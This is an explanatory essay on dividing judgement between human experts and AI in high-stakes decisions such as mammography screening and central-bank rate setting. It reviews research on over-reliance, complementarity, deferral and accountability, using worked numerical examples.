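# Human and AI judgement in high-stakes expert decisions, and who answers for the result

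## Who does what when experts decide with AI

Doctors, judges, social workers and central bankers now often see the output of an AI system when they make a decision. It may be a risk score, a forecast, a marked-up image or a page of drafted reasoning. Researchers who study these decisions want to know which parts of the work should go to the person and which to the machine, whether the two together judge better than either alone, and who answers for the result. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm that is hard to undo. It is an expert decision when making it well takes long training and the people it affects cannot easily check it. Setting an interest rate and reading a mammogram both meet these definitions.

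On 28 October 2026 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the main US interest rate, voted 10–2 to keep it between 3.75% and 4% (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). The two dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted to raise it by a quarter of a percentage point. All twelve voters had the same published figures. According to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*, consumer prices had risen in September at their fastest pace in five months, largely because of energy costs, while unemployment had barely moved. New data on the committee's preferred measure of inflation was due the next morning.

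In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and some cases then go to a consensus conference or to arbitration, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. The woman gets either a letter saying that all is well or an invitation to return for more tests.

AI can be used in both decisions at any of five steps. The first is collecting data. Software can pull remarks about wages out of thousands of company reports, or check that an X-ray is sharp enough to read. The second is predicting inflation a year from now, or the chance that the X-ray shows cancer. The third is recommending an action, such as raising rates by 25 basis points or recalling the woman, which requires both a prediction and a separate judgement of how bad each kind of mistake would be. The fourth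 is making the decision, which commits the institution. The fifth is explaining the decision in the committee's statement or the patient's file. A language model can draft a fluent explanation even if it wasn't used to make the decision.

The steps overlap. Once a clinic adopts a rule to send every image above a certain score to a second radiologist, a prediction becomes an instruction, and whoever picked the cut-off has made part of the decision in advance for thousands of women.

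### Dividing the work

The baseline is the German routine of two radiologists and a conference, in which people decide without AI. Most of the alternatives have been tried somewhere in breast screening.

When AI acts as an adviser, the person sees its output and then decides. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram with the software's support. When AI acts as a second reader, the software assesses the image separately and its result counts alongside the radiologist's. The same review describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD also tested the software as a third reader, in addition to two radiologists who could not see its results. Images above a set risk score then went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist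 had flagged them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Hiding the results lets the radiologists form their own view before the software's output can influence it.

Deferral means that the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. The Swedish MASAI trial comes close to this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the trial's software scored every image from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read images scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Because a radiologist still read every image, the software cleared nobody by itself. Under full deferral, the women with the lowest scores would be cleared without a radiologist seeing their images.

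Finally, the AI can decide subject to a human veto. Automated process plants have run this way for decades. The control system keeps the process steady, and an operator takes over if something looks wrong. A central bank that worked this way would let a formula set interest rates unless the committee voted to stop it.

Many policies require a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. The phrase doesn't specify how closely the person must check the output. A radiologist who studies an image for a minute satisfies the rule, as does a clerk who clicks "approve" forty times an hour.

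### One hundred invented cases

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each judge the same 100 images, and the correct answers are confirmed later. Working alone, the radiologist gets 80 right and the AI gets 90 right. The radiologist then reviews the images with the AI's answers on screen and makes the final decision on each. Where the two agree, the radiologist keeps the answer.

| | Images | Radiologist alone: right | AI alone: right | Radiologist with AI: right |
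|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right alone | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 0 | 16 | 9 |
| Only the radiologist right | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Both wrong alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **90** | **86** |

The radiologist and the software together score 86, compared with 80 for the radiologist alone. This is augmentation, which means the person is more accurate with AI than without it. It falls short of complementarity, which requires the pair to be more accurate than either one alone. A hospital that compared only these two scores would call the result a success, which would be reasonable if its real alternative was the radiologist working unaided. But it would miss that the software alone makes four fewer mistakes than the pair.

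The final score depended on the 22 images on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. The radiologist overrode the AI (made a final decision that departed from its recommendation) on ten of them. Three of those overrides corrected an error and seven introduced one, so the AI's score of 90 became a final score of 86. Tossing a coin over each disputed image would have produced 85 on average. There was still room for complementarity, since taking the right side in every dispute would have given 96.

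Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, report that people generally do better with a strong AI than without one, but that in the vast majority of quantitative studies the person and AI together still do worse than the AI alone. They also point out that many studies never compared the two together with the AI alone.

The radiologist rejected correct AI advice seven times, which is under-reliance. Over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, clearly happened three times, when the radiologist gave up a correct answer. The four images that the radiologist and the AI both got wrong are harder to classify, because the radiologist followed wrong advice but would have erred without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes a related point when it criticises research that only counts how often people agree with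 the AI, since that count doesn't show whether the advice changed a decision or improved it. The paper also distinguishes reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. For example, a doctor who distrusts a system may still follow it because the clinic is full.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It is a main cause of over-reliance, but people can also over-rely on a machine when they do check. For example, a radiologist may examine an image carefully and then be persuaded by the machine's incorrect marking.

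### Meehl and the broken leg

In his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. He called it clinical prediction when a person weighs the facts in their head, and statistical prediction when a fixed rule combines them, so that the same facts always yield the same forecast. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his conclusion that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, the number depending on how strict one is about admitting them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later concluded that the exception should have counted as a tie because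 its statistics were inflated.

The formulas were crude. For one study of Illinois parolees, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of crime, were in a prisoner's favor. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would succeed on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, slightly better than the 76% for Burgess's tally. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the tally. Unlike the tally, the psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside.

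Another study in the book, done before 1954, comes closer to the modern question. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year marks of 543 college students. Those who knew the formula's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only of borderline significance. Poor forecasters who could use the formula's table did as well as the good ones. This is roughly the pattern seen with the 100 images.

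Meehl was cautious about generalising the finding. Nearly all his studies were about predicting one of three things (success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis), and often nobody knew how skilled the clinicians were. Grove and Meehl's later count is much broader. Of its 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician, with no visible pattern among the 8. A study counted as a win only if the difference was about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions being right. "Formulas beat experts" therefore overstates the finding, since nearly half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl are inclined to award ties to the formula because it costs less. That seems fair for a parole forecast, but less so when the expert has to be present anyway.

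Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would still rely on the formula. A broken-leg case is one in which the person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks.

It is hard to tell a broken leg from a hunch. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, but this private information (what the expert knows about a case and the machine does not) seldom made them more accurate than the formula. Most extra facts about a patient or a defendant are neither as decisive as a broken leg nor as obvious.

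### Bainbridge and the idle operator

One could read Meehl as advice to let the formula decide and keep a person on hand for exceptions like the broken leg. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic reason to doubt that this person will do the job well. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, where a machine runs things and a human takes over in an emergency.

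She argues that skills fade without use, so a once expert operator who has spent years watching an automatic system "may now be an inexperienced one". The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. People who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in at once has no time to do this. The first people to supervise an automated plant also rely on skills they learned running it by hand, which their successors never learn.

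Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's deepest objection would hold even for a monitor who never tired. The designers installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than people do, so she calls it an "impossible task" for people to check its decisions using their own judgement.

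She suggested remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

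*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that relies on other people's studies, and some of it, such as the discussion of watching dials for long periods, does not apply to a rate-setting committee. Its claim about knowledge does apply: people keep knowledge available only by using it, and build it only by using it and getting feedback on the results. This affects a young radiologist who has never read an image without the software's markings, or an economist who stopped building forecasts when the model got good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the same concern about medicine. Together, Meehl and Bainbridge imply that as the machine improves, fewer cases will need a person, and that person will be less prepared for them.

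### Deciding, causing, answering and paying

Bainbridge described the monitor's job as "very boring but very responsible". "Responsible" can mean several things, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI.

Suppose a woman's mammogram gets a low AI score. One radiologist reads it, sees nothing and sends her home, and a year later she is found to have a cancer that was visible on the image. The radiologist made the decision, but shares causal responsibility with the developers whose software gave the low score and the manager who ruled that low scores need only one reader, because a different choice by any of them might have led to the cancer being found earlier. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. It may fall on the head of the screening programme, who never saw the image. Legal liability is exposure to damages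 or penalties under the law. Depending on the country, it may fall on the hospital as employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

The rate decision comes apart along other lines. Twelve people made it. Next year's inflation will have many causes besides their vote, energy prices among them. Kevin Warsh, the chairman, took questions from reporters afterwards, but reporters can impose no consequences; Congress can. Liability hardly enters, since a builder who goes bankrupt after a rate rise has no realistic claim against the people who voted for it. (President Trump's attempt to fire Cook, which she is fighting, is no example of accountability for a vote. It rests on allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies.)

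An AI system can take over decisions and help cause harm, but no legislature can usefully summon it and no court can make it pay. Accountability and liability stay with people and organisations, and may fall on someone who did little of the judging. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an automated system causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

### Decisions nobody can mark

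The table of 100 images is possible because missed cancers eventually become apparent. Hemmer and colleagues define complementarity with the same condition, that the right answer may be unknown at the time but someone can establish it later. Screening comes close to meeting this condition. Courts and child protection meet it only in part, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have come back for his trial.

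An interest-rate decision does not meet this condition, because nobody will ever observe the American economy of 2027 as it would have been had Cook and Hammack won the vote. Even a perfect forecast of both paths would not settle which decision was right, since two members could agree on every number and still differ over how much unemployment is worth accepting for lower inflation. Without a right answer, nobody can count correct decisions, so over-reliance and complementarity cannot be measured.

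Grove and Meehl have a partial reply to clinicians who told them that their job was to change what happens to people, not to predict it. They answered that anyone who chooses an action is relying on a prediction of what it will do. A central bank relies on predictions too. Its inflation forecasts can be scored against what happens, and an AI may turn out to forecast better than the staff. But each forecast assumes some path for interest rates, and a good score doesn't show how to weigh inflation against jobs. For that part of the decision, people can examine only the reasons the bank's policymakers gave and whether they vote the same way when the same facts recur.

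## When a person and an AI together can beat either alone

In the example of 100 invented images, the radiologist and the software together did worse than the software alone because most of the radiologist's overrides were wrong. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show how such disagreements must turn out for the two together to beat either alone.

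### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Their framework needs three answers for every yes-or-no case. The person first answers without help, the AI answers, and then the person makes a final decision knowing both answers. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. A clinic that shows the AI's output from the start never records the person's unaided answer, so it could not fill in the table below.

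The counts come from two of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions of the large bowel from video clips.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
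| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

Human Correction means that when the final decision follows the person's first answer rather than the AI's, it is right more often than wrong. The knee radiologists did not meet this condition. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept a right answer 202 times and a wrong one 238 times. Algorithmic Correction is the same condition for decisions that follow the AI's answer rather than the person's first answer. The radiologists met this one, switching to a right answer 46 times and to a wrong one 21 times. Agreement means that whenever the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer is the final decision.

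According to the paper's Theorem 1, if agreement holds, the pair achieves complementarity exactly when it passes both tests. Under agreement, nobody overturns a shared answer, so the final decisions differ from the AI's answers only where the person refused its advice. Each right refusal gains the pair one correct decision over the AI, and each wrong refusal loses one. The pair therefore beats the AI only if right refusals outnumber wrong ones, which is Human Correction. Comparing the final decisions with the person's first answers gives Algorithmic Correction in the same way. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only Human Correction needs checking, since a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

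Real doctors do sometimes overturn a shared answer. The knee radiologists did it 12 times, and 11 of those changes spoiled a right answer. Theorem 4 drops the agreement condition and adds a term for such cases:

- Pair minus AI = (right refusals − wrong refusals) + (shared errors fixed − shared right answers spoiled)
- Pair minus person = (right switches − wrong switches) + (shared errors fixed − shared right answers spoiled)

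Complementarity means that both totals are positive. In the knee study, the first total is (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46. The radiologists with AI were right 77% of the time, less often than the AI alone, at 80%. The second total is +15, a small augmentation over the radiologists' own 76%. In the colorectal study, the totals are +775 and +359, both positive, so this team achieved complementarity. The endoscopists were right 80% of the time with the AI and 77% on their own, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

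These formulas are true by definition, so no data could contradict them. Campagner and colleagues claim slightly too much when they describe one of the studies as "empirical validation" of Theorem 1. The framework is useful because it shows where the loss occurs. Two hospitals can have the same disappointing total but need opposite remedies if doctors at one ignore good advice and doctors at the other accept bad advice.

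### The seven clinical studies

| Study | AI used | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Right refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
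| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Only the last three showed complementarity. In those three, the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, while in the four failures the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". On their account, a strong AI discourages doctors from intervening, so they stop catching the broken-leg cases in which it is wrong.

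The counts fit that account poorly. Across the four failures, doctors gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice 169 times, but rejected right advice 1,339 times. When the AI disagreed with the knee radiologists, they kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones. The colorectal endoscopists kept 64% of their right answers and 23% of their wrong ones. They deferred to the AI much more often, and this helped because they were better at telling when to do it.

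A weaker version of the trap remains. When the AI is the better judge, it is right in most disputes, so a doctor who rejects its advice indiscriminately will do more harm than good.

The colitis study shows that a pair can do better than either the doctor or the AI alone despite heavy under-reliance on the AI. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice about twice as often as they took it (345 times against 174). The pair still did better because the doctors were more accurate than the AI to start with and were right more often than wrong when they rejected its advice.

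Nobody designed these studies to test the theory, and seven is a small number. Five used a simulated AI, and the two that used a real one were both successes, so the type of AI could explain some of what looks like an effect of its accuracy. The inflammatory-lesion study failed Human Correction by 14 decisions out of 4,480, which could easily be chance. In three studies, the decision counts do not match the stated numbers of readers and cases. For example, seven orthopaedists reading 12 spinal X-rays would make 84 decisions, but the paper reports 288. The nine-point gain in that study should carry little weight until someone explains the difference.

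### Making different mistakes

Suppose again that a radiologist is right on 80 of 100 images and software is right on 90. If the software's ten mistakes are all among the radiologist's twenty, the pair cannot get more than 90 right, even if they settle every disagreement correctly. If the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only about two images, so settling every disagreement correctly would get about 98 right. The radiologist and the software are each as accurate in the second case as in the first. Hiring a better radiologist would not raise that maximum if the extra images they get right are ones the software already had right.

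Hemmer and colleagues trace such differences to information and capability. Information differed in one of their experiments, where an AI estimated house prices from a table of data and people who saw its estimates could also look at a photograph of the house. Capability differs when two judges process the same image differently. The researchers report complementarity from both sources.

Private information has an extra advantage, because the person often knows that they have it. When a patient tells a doctor something that is not in the record, the doctor has both a different view and a reason to think that the AI is wrong in this case, which helps in deciding whose judgement to follow. But Grove and Meehl's count gives little reason to expect much from this, since clinicians who knew more than the formula seldom did better than it.

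In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how far people and machines make the same mistakes. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 pictures, blurred with varying amounts of noise, into 16 categories such as boats, bears and ovens. People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Their model assumes that each answer is based on hidden scores for every category, and it estimates how strongly two judges' scores correlate. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

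Unlike the usual test of complementarity, theirs requires a person paired with a network to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. A screening programme faces a similar comparison when it considers replacing its second radiologist. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network were similarly accurate, within what Steyvers and colleagues call a "relatively narrow band". The band is wider when their mistakes are less correlated, but it still has limits when the correlation is zero. Within the band, a network that was less accurate than a person could still add more than a second person would.

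In this study a statistical model combined the answers, so the results show how much useful information the two judgements contain. A radiologist combining them by eye might extract less. Noisy pictures of ovens are also quite different from medical images. The benefit of asking people how sure they are still seems likely to carry over to medicine. With the noisiest pictures and the simplest version of the model, confidence ratings raised accuracy from 64% to 69%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same approach to language models.

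A central bank should also worry about correlated errors. If its economists and its model learn from the same published series, they will probably miss the same turning points. When two inflation forecasts are equally accurate, averaging them halves the mean squared error if their errors are uncorrelated, but cuts it by only a tenth if the correlation is 0.8.

### How much weight to give each side

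Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study what happens when the person's influence varies from case to case. They imagine a doctor and an algorithm that each grade a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 of a grade on average, and the algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are type A and half are type B.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Combined error |
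|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.50** | | **0.45** |

The combination beats both because the doctor gets more weight where the doctor is better. In another scenario, the weights are the same but the errors are less lopsided: the doctor's are 1 on type A and 0.5 on type B, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The combined error is then 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If the doctor instead has 90% of the weight on type A and 10% on type B, the combined error rises to 0.79, worse than either alone.

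The general condition is short. For each type of case *i*, let *p* be its share of all cases, *w* the weight on the person, *h* the person's error and *a* the algorithm's. When the algorithm is better on average, complementarity requires

Σ *pᵢwᵢ*(*hᵢ* − *aᵢ*) < 0.

In other words, the person must be better than the algorithm on average when each case is weighted by the person's influence on it. This rules out any fixed weight, because if the doctor has the same share of influence with every patient, the combined error lies between 0.5 and 0.75. It also rules out complementarity whenever one side is better on every type of case. The two sides can still find the same cases hard, such as low-resolution images, as long as one does much worse on them than the other.

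These proofs assume that within each type the combined error lies between the person's and the algorithm's. That assumption suits decisions in which someone has to choose one answer or the other, but it excludes the gain from averaging a forecast that is too high with one that is too low. A central bank that averages its staff's forecast with a model's at fixed weights may therefore still beat both.

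Under the same assumption, complementarity always leaves at least one type of patient worse off than with the unaided doctor. In the table this is type B, whose error rises from 0.35 to 0.46. For every type to gain, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, which would make complementarity impossible. Donahue and colleagues point out that this matters a great deal if the types correspond to race or sex.

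### Why confidence cannot settle every dispute

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that following whichever side is more confident can backfire, even when both the person and the AI are perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means, for example, that of all the cases to which one side gives a 90% chance, 90% turn out positive.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess 100 suspicious lesions.

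| Lesions | Doctor's probability of cancer | AI's probability of cancer | Actually malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 90% | 72 |
| 8 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 12 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI assess the same 100 lesions, and both are calibrated. Each gives 80 lesions a 90% chance of being malignant, and 72 of those are. Each gives the other 20 lesions a 20% chance, and 4 of those are. Either alone would classify 88 lesions correctly. They disagree on 16 lesions, all of them benign. If the more confident side wins each dispute, the pair calls all 16 malignant and classifies only 80 lesions correctly. Averaging the two probabilities gives each disputed lesion a 55% chance, so the result is the same. The doctor's 90% is accurate across all the lesions that receive it, but not among those where the AI disagrees.

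Peng and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Any fixed rule that turns the two sides' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situation, do worse than the less accurate side, unless it in effect always follows the same side. The result covers rules that receive a calibrated probability for each case, so it is stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a result about rules that use only each side's overall accuracy. However, the theorem only rules out a guarantee. It does not show that a given rule will fail in a given hospital, or how often.

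The theorem allows one exception, when one side is completely certain and, because it is calibrated, always right in those cases. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one side decide and the other override only obvious errors, which is very close to what Meehl recommended for the broken leg. But people feel certain much more often than they should.

The other solution is to keep records. Someone who had tracked past disagreements between this doctor and this AI would know that such lesions turn out to be benign, and would get 96 right using the same probabilities.

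### Deferral

A deferral system learns from past cases that record the AI's answer, the person's answer and the truth. For each new case, it estimates whether the AI or the person is more likely to err, and passes the case to the person if the AI is. For Donahue and colleagues' patients, an ideal system would leave type A to the algorithm and send type B to the doctor. The average error would be 0.275, compared with 0.45 when the doctor and algorithm blended their views.

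A cut-off based only on the AI's own risk score, like the one that set the number of readers in the Swedish screening trial, uses less information because the score reflects how likely a cancer is, but not which cases radiologists read better than the software.

Campagner and colleagues trace deferral to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. They also cite De Toni and colleagues, who later found that achieving complementarity this way is in general computationally infeasible, so designers have to use approximations. Campagner and colleagues themselves object that deferral is delegation. Only one side ends up judging each case, so the system cannot use what the two might have worked out together. In practice, the records may also go out of date. A doctor who once read every image and now sees only the hard ones may get better at those through practice or, if Bainbridge is right about skills,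 worse at reading images in general.

### What changes as the AI gets better

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will disagree on 260 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the person will be right in 80 of those. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they will disagree on 206 cases, and the person will be right in eight. A person who correctly overrules the second AI in all eight cases will improve on its accuracy only if they wrongly overrule it in at most seven of the other 198. Even settling every disagreement correctly would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point over the AI alone.

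*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies, people do better with AI simply because the AI is more accurate than they are, so they could have achieved the same improvement by always following it. In such cases, it is unclear why a person should be involved, except for ethical or legal reasons. This also suggests that complementarity, already uncommon in experiments, will get harder to achieve where the AI improves on every kind of case.

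An AI's average accuracy can rise without it becoming better on every type of case. A model can learn more from the same medical records, but its data still does not include what the patient told the doctor this morning. The person's contribution to prediction therefore narrows to facts outside the data, and its value depends on how often those facts are decisive. For example, a central bank governor setting interest rates may be able to improve on the model's forecast after hearing from several large employers about changes that the official figures do not yet show.

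### Authority and effort

All these models treat the person's accuracy as fixed, although it depends partly on how hard the person tries. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple reason why people may not try. Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to a caseworker, who would be right five percentage points more often than the AI if she worked through the case herself. Doing so would earn her an extra 50 cents on average. If avoiding the work is worth more than that to her, it is rational for her to accept the AI's answer even though she is the better judge. The paper proposes a bonus for deciding independently.

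In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that can give the final decision to an AI or to a human agent. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants. The human can find out more about what each option would bring, but only by making an effort, and has less reason to make it if the AI decides. An organisation that wants this effort is more likely to give the human the decision, even though the human will sometimes make choices it would not have made. It also has reason to invest less in the AI's reliability, and may even adopt a biased AI.

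The logic is older than AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (the ability to get one's choice implemented). In their model, subordinates gather less information when a boss has both the right to overrule them and the knowledge to do it. A boss can therefore sometimes get better work from them by staying uninformed, which commits the boss to not interfering.

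In child protection, for example, a social worker who knows that a risk score will settle the case has little reason to visit the family again. If the decision is hers, she has more reason to go, and the visit may reveal something the score lacks. But if the score is usually right, *When Thinking Pays Off* implies that she may accept it without another visit, which is presumably why a less reliable AI can look attractive in Athey and colleagues' model. Choosing a less reliable AI would be hard to explain to a family harmed by a bad score. The argument also depends entirely on how strongly effort responds to authority, which a model cannot establish without evidence.

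### Complementarity as evidence about a process

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think researchers expect too much of complementarity. It can be established only in hindsight, and it ignores the time and training needed to achieve the gain. It is also a relative measure, so a poor doctor and a poor AI can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone.

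One proposal is to treat a record of complementarity, in which a person and an AI together have done better than either alone, as evidence that their procedure is reliable. It draws on reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor using AI cannot check it, but can reasonably accept it if the whole procedure, including the doctor's habits and the clinic's rules, is reliable. Other evidence of reliability is that the procedure meets the standards of the field and that the institution trains its users, monitors errors and controls software updates.

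Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. A doctor who always followed an AI that never made mistakes would be part of a perfectly reliable process, even though the pair could not beat the AI alone. Their second example is a mathematics student and a free chatbot who correct some of each other's errors and do better together than either would alone. But nobody has validated the chatbot for the task, and the process as a whole is only weakly reliable. In the third example, a forensic examiner compares voices using a speaker-recognition tool. She and the tool nearly always agree, and each further round of checking takes time and must be documented for court. They suggest counting the gain from complementarity as worthwhile only if it outweighs the resources needed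 to achieve it, with each institution deciding how to weigh the two. They also advise regulators not to make complementarity a compliance target.

The proposal gives less definite answers than a score, because two regulators could weigh the same evidence about a clinic differently and reach opposite conclusions. Ferrario and colleagues accept that the weights depend on context. Interest-rate decisions have no such score, but outsiders can still check whether the central bank tests its models and records why policymakers departed from them.

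## Experiments comparing experts, AI and the two together

Researchers can test people, an AI and the two together on cases with known answers, although this doesn't work for interest-rate decisions, which nobody can score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which ruled out the many studies that never test the AI alone. The experiments yielded 370 results because one experiment often tested several versions of a system or used several measures of success.

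### The average loss

The results were in different units, such as accuracy, error rates and ratings of quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted them all to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), with a correction for small samples. If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. In the table below, g compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, so a positive g means complementarity.

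| Experiments | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

When people working with AI are compared with people alone, g is +0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.74). The average result is therefore augmentation without complementarity, as with the radiologist and the 100 invented images. The 0.64 is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing that AI helps people are more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of people or AI alone.

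That comparison has a smaller flaw, which makes the pairs look slightly worse than they are. It measures each pair against either the expert or the AI, whichever scored higher in the experiment, but a hospital choosing between a radiologist and software has to choose before it sees the scores. The higher score is also partly due to luck, especially when the test had as few as 15 images.

About 85% of the results came from tasks with fixed options, such as diagnosing a case or spotting a deepfake. Only 34 came from creating content, and their average gain could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is stronger. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, goes further and describes human-AI pairs as often outperforming either one alone at "creative tasks", a category in which it includes answering questions in a chat. By that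 definition, drafting a central bank's statement would count as creative, unlike choosing the interest rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how people split the work. Someone writing a document can supply the idea and leave the routine paragraphs to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a sizeable loss to a large gain.

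The last two rows of the table matter most for experts. In one set of experiments, crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) used the same screen for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

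Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. It fits these numbers, since someone barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for deciding who is right when they and the AI disagree. It also fits the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, in which the doctors who achieved complementarity were the ones more accurate than the AI to begin with. However, the experiments did not randomly assign skill, so something else could explain the difference. For example, people's mistakes about birds may have overlapped less with the AI's than their mistakes about hotel reviews did.

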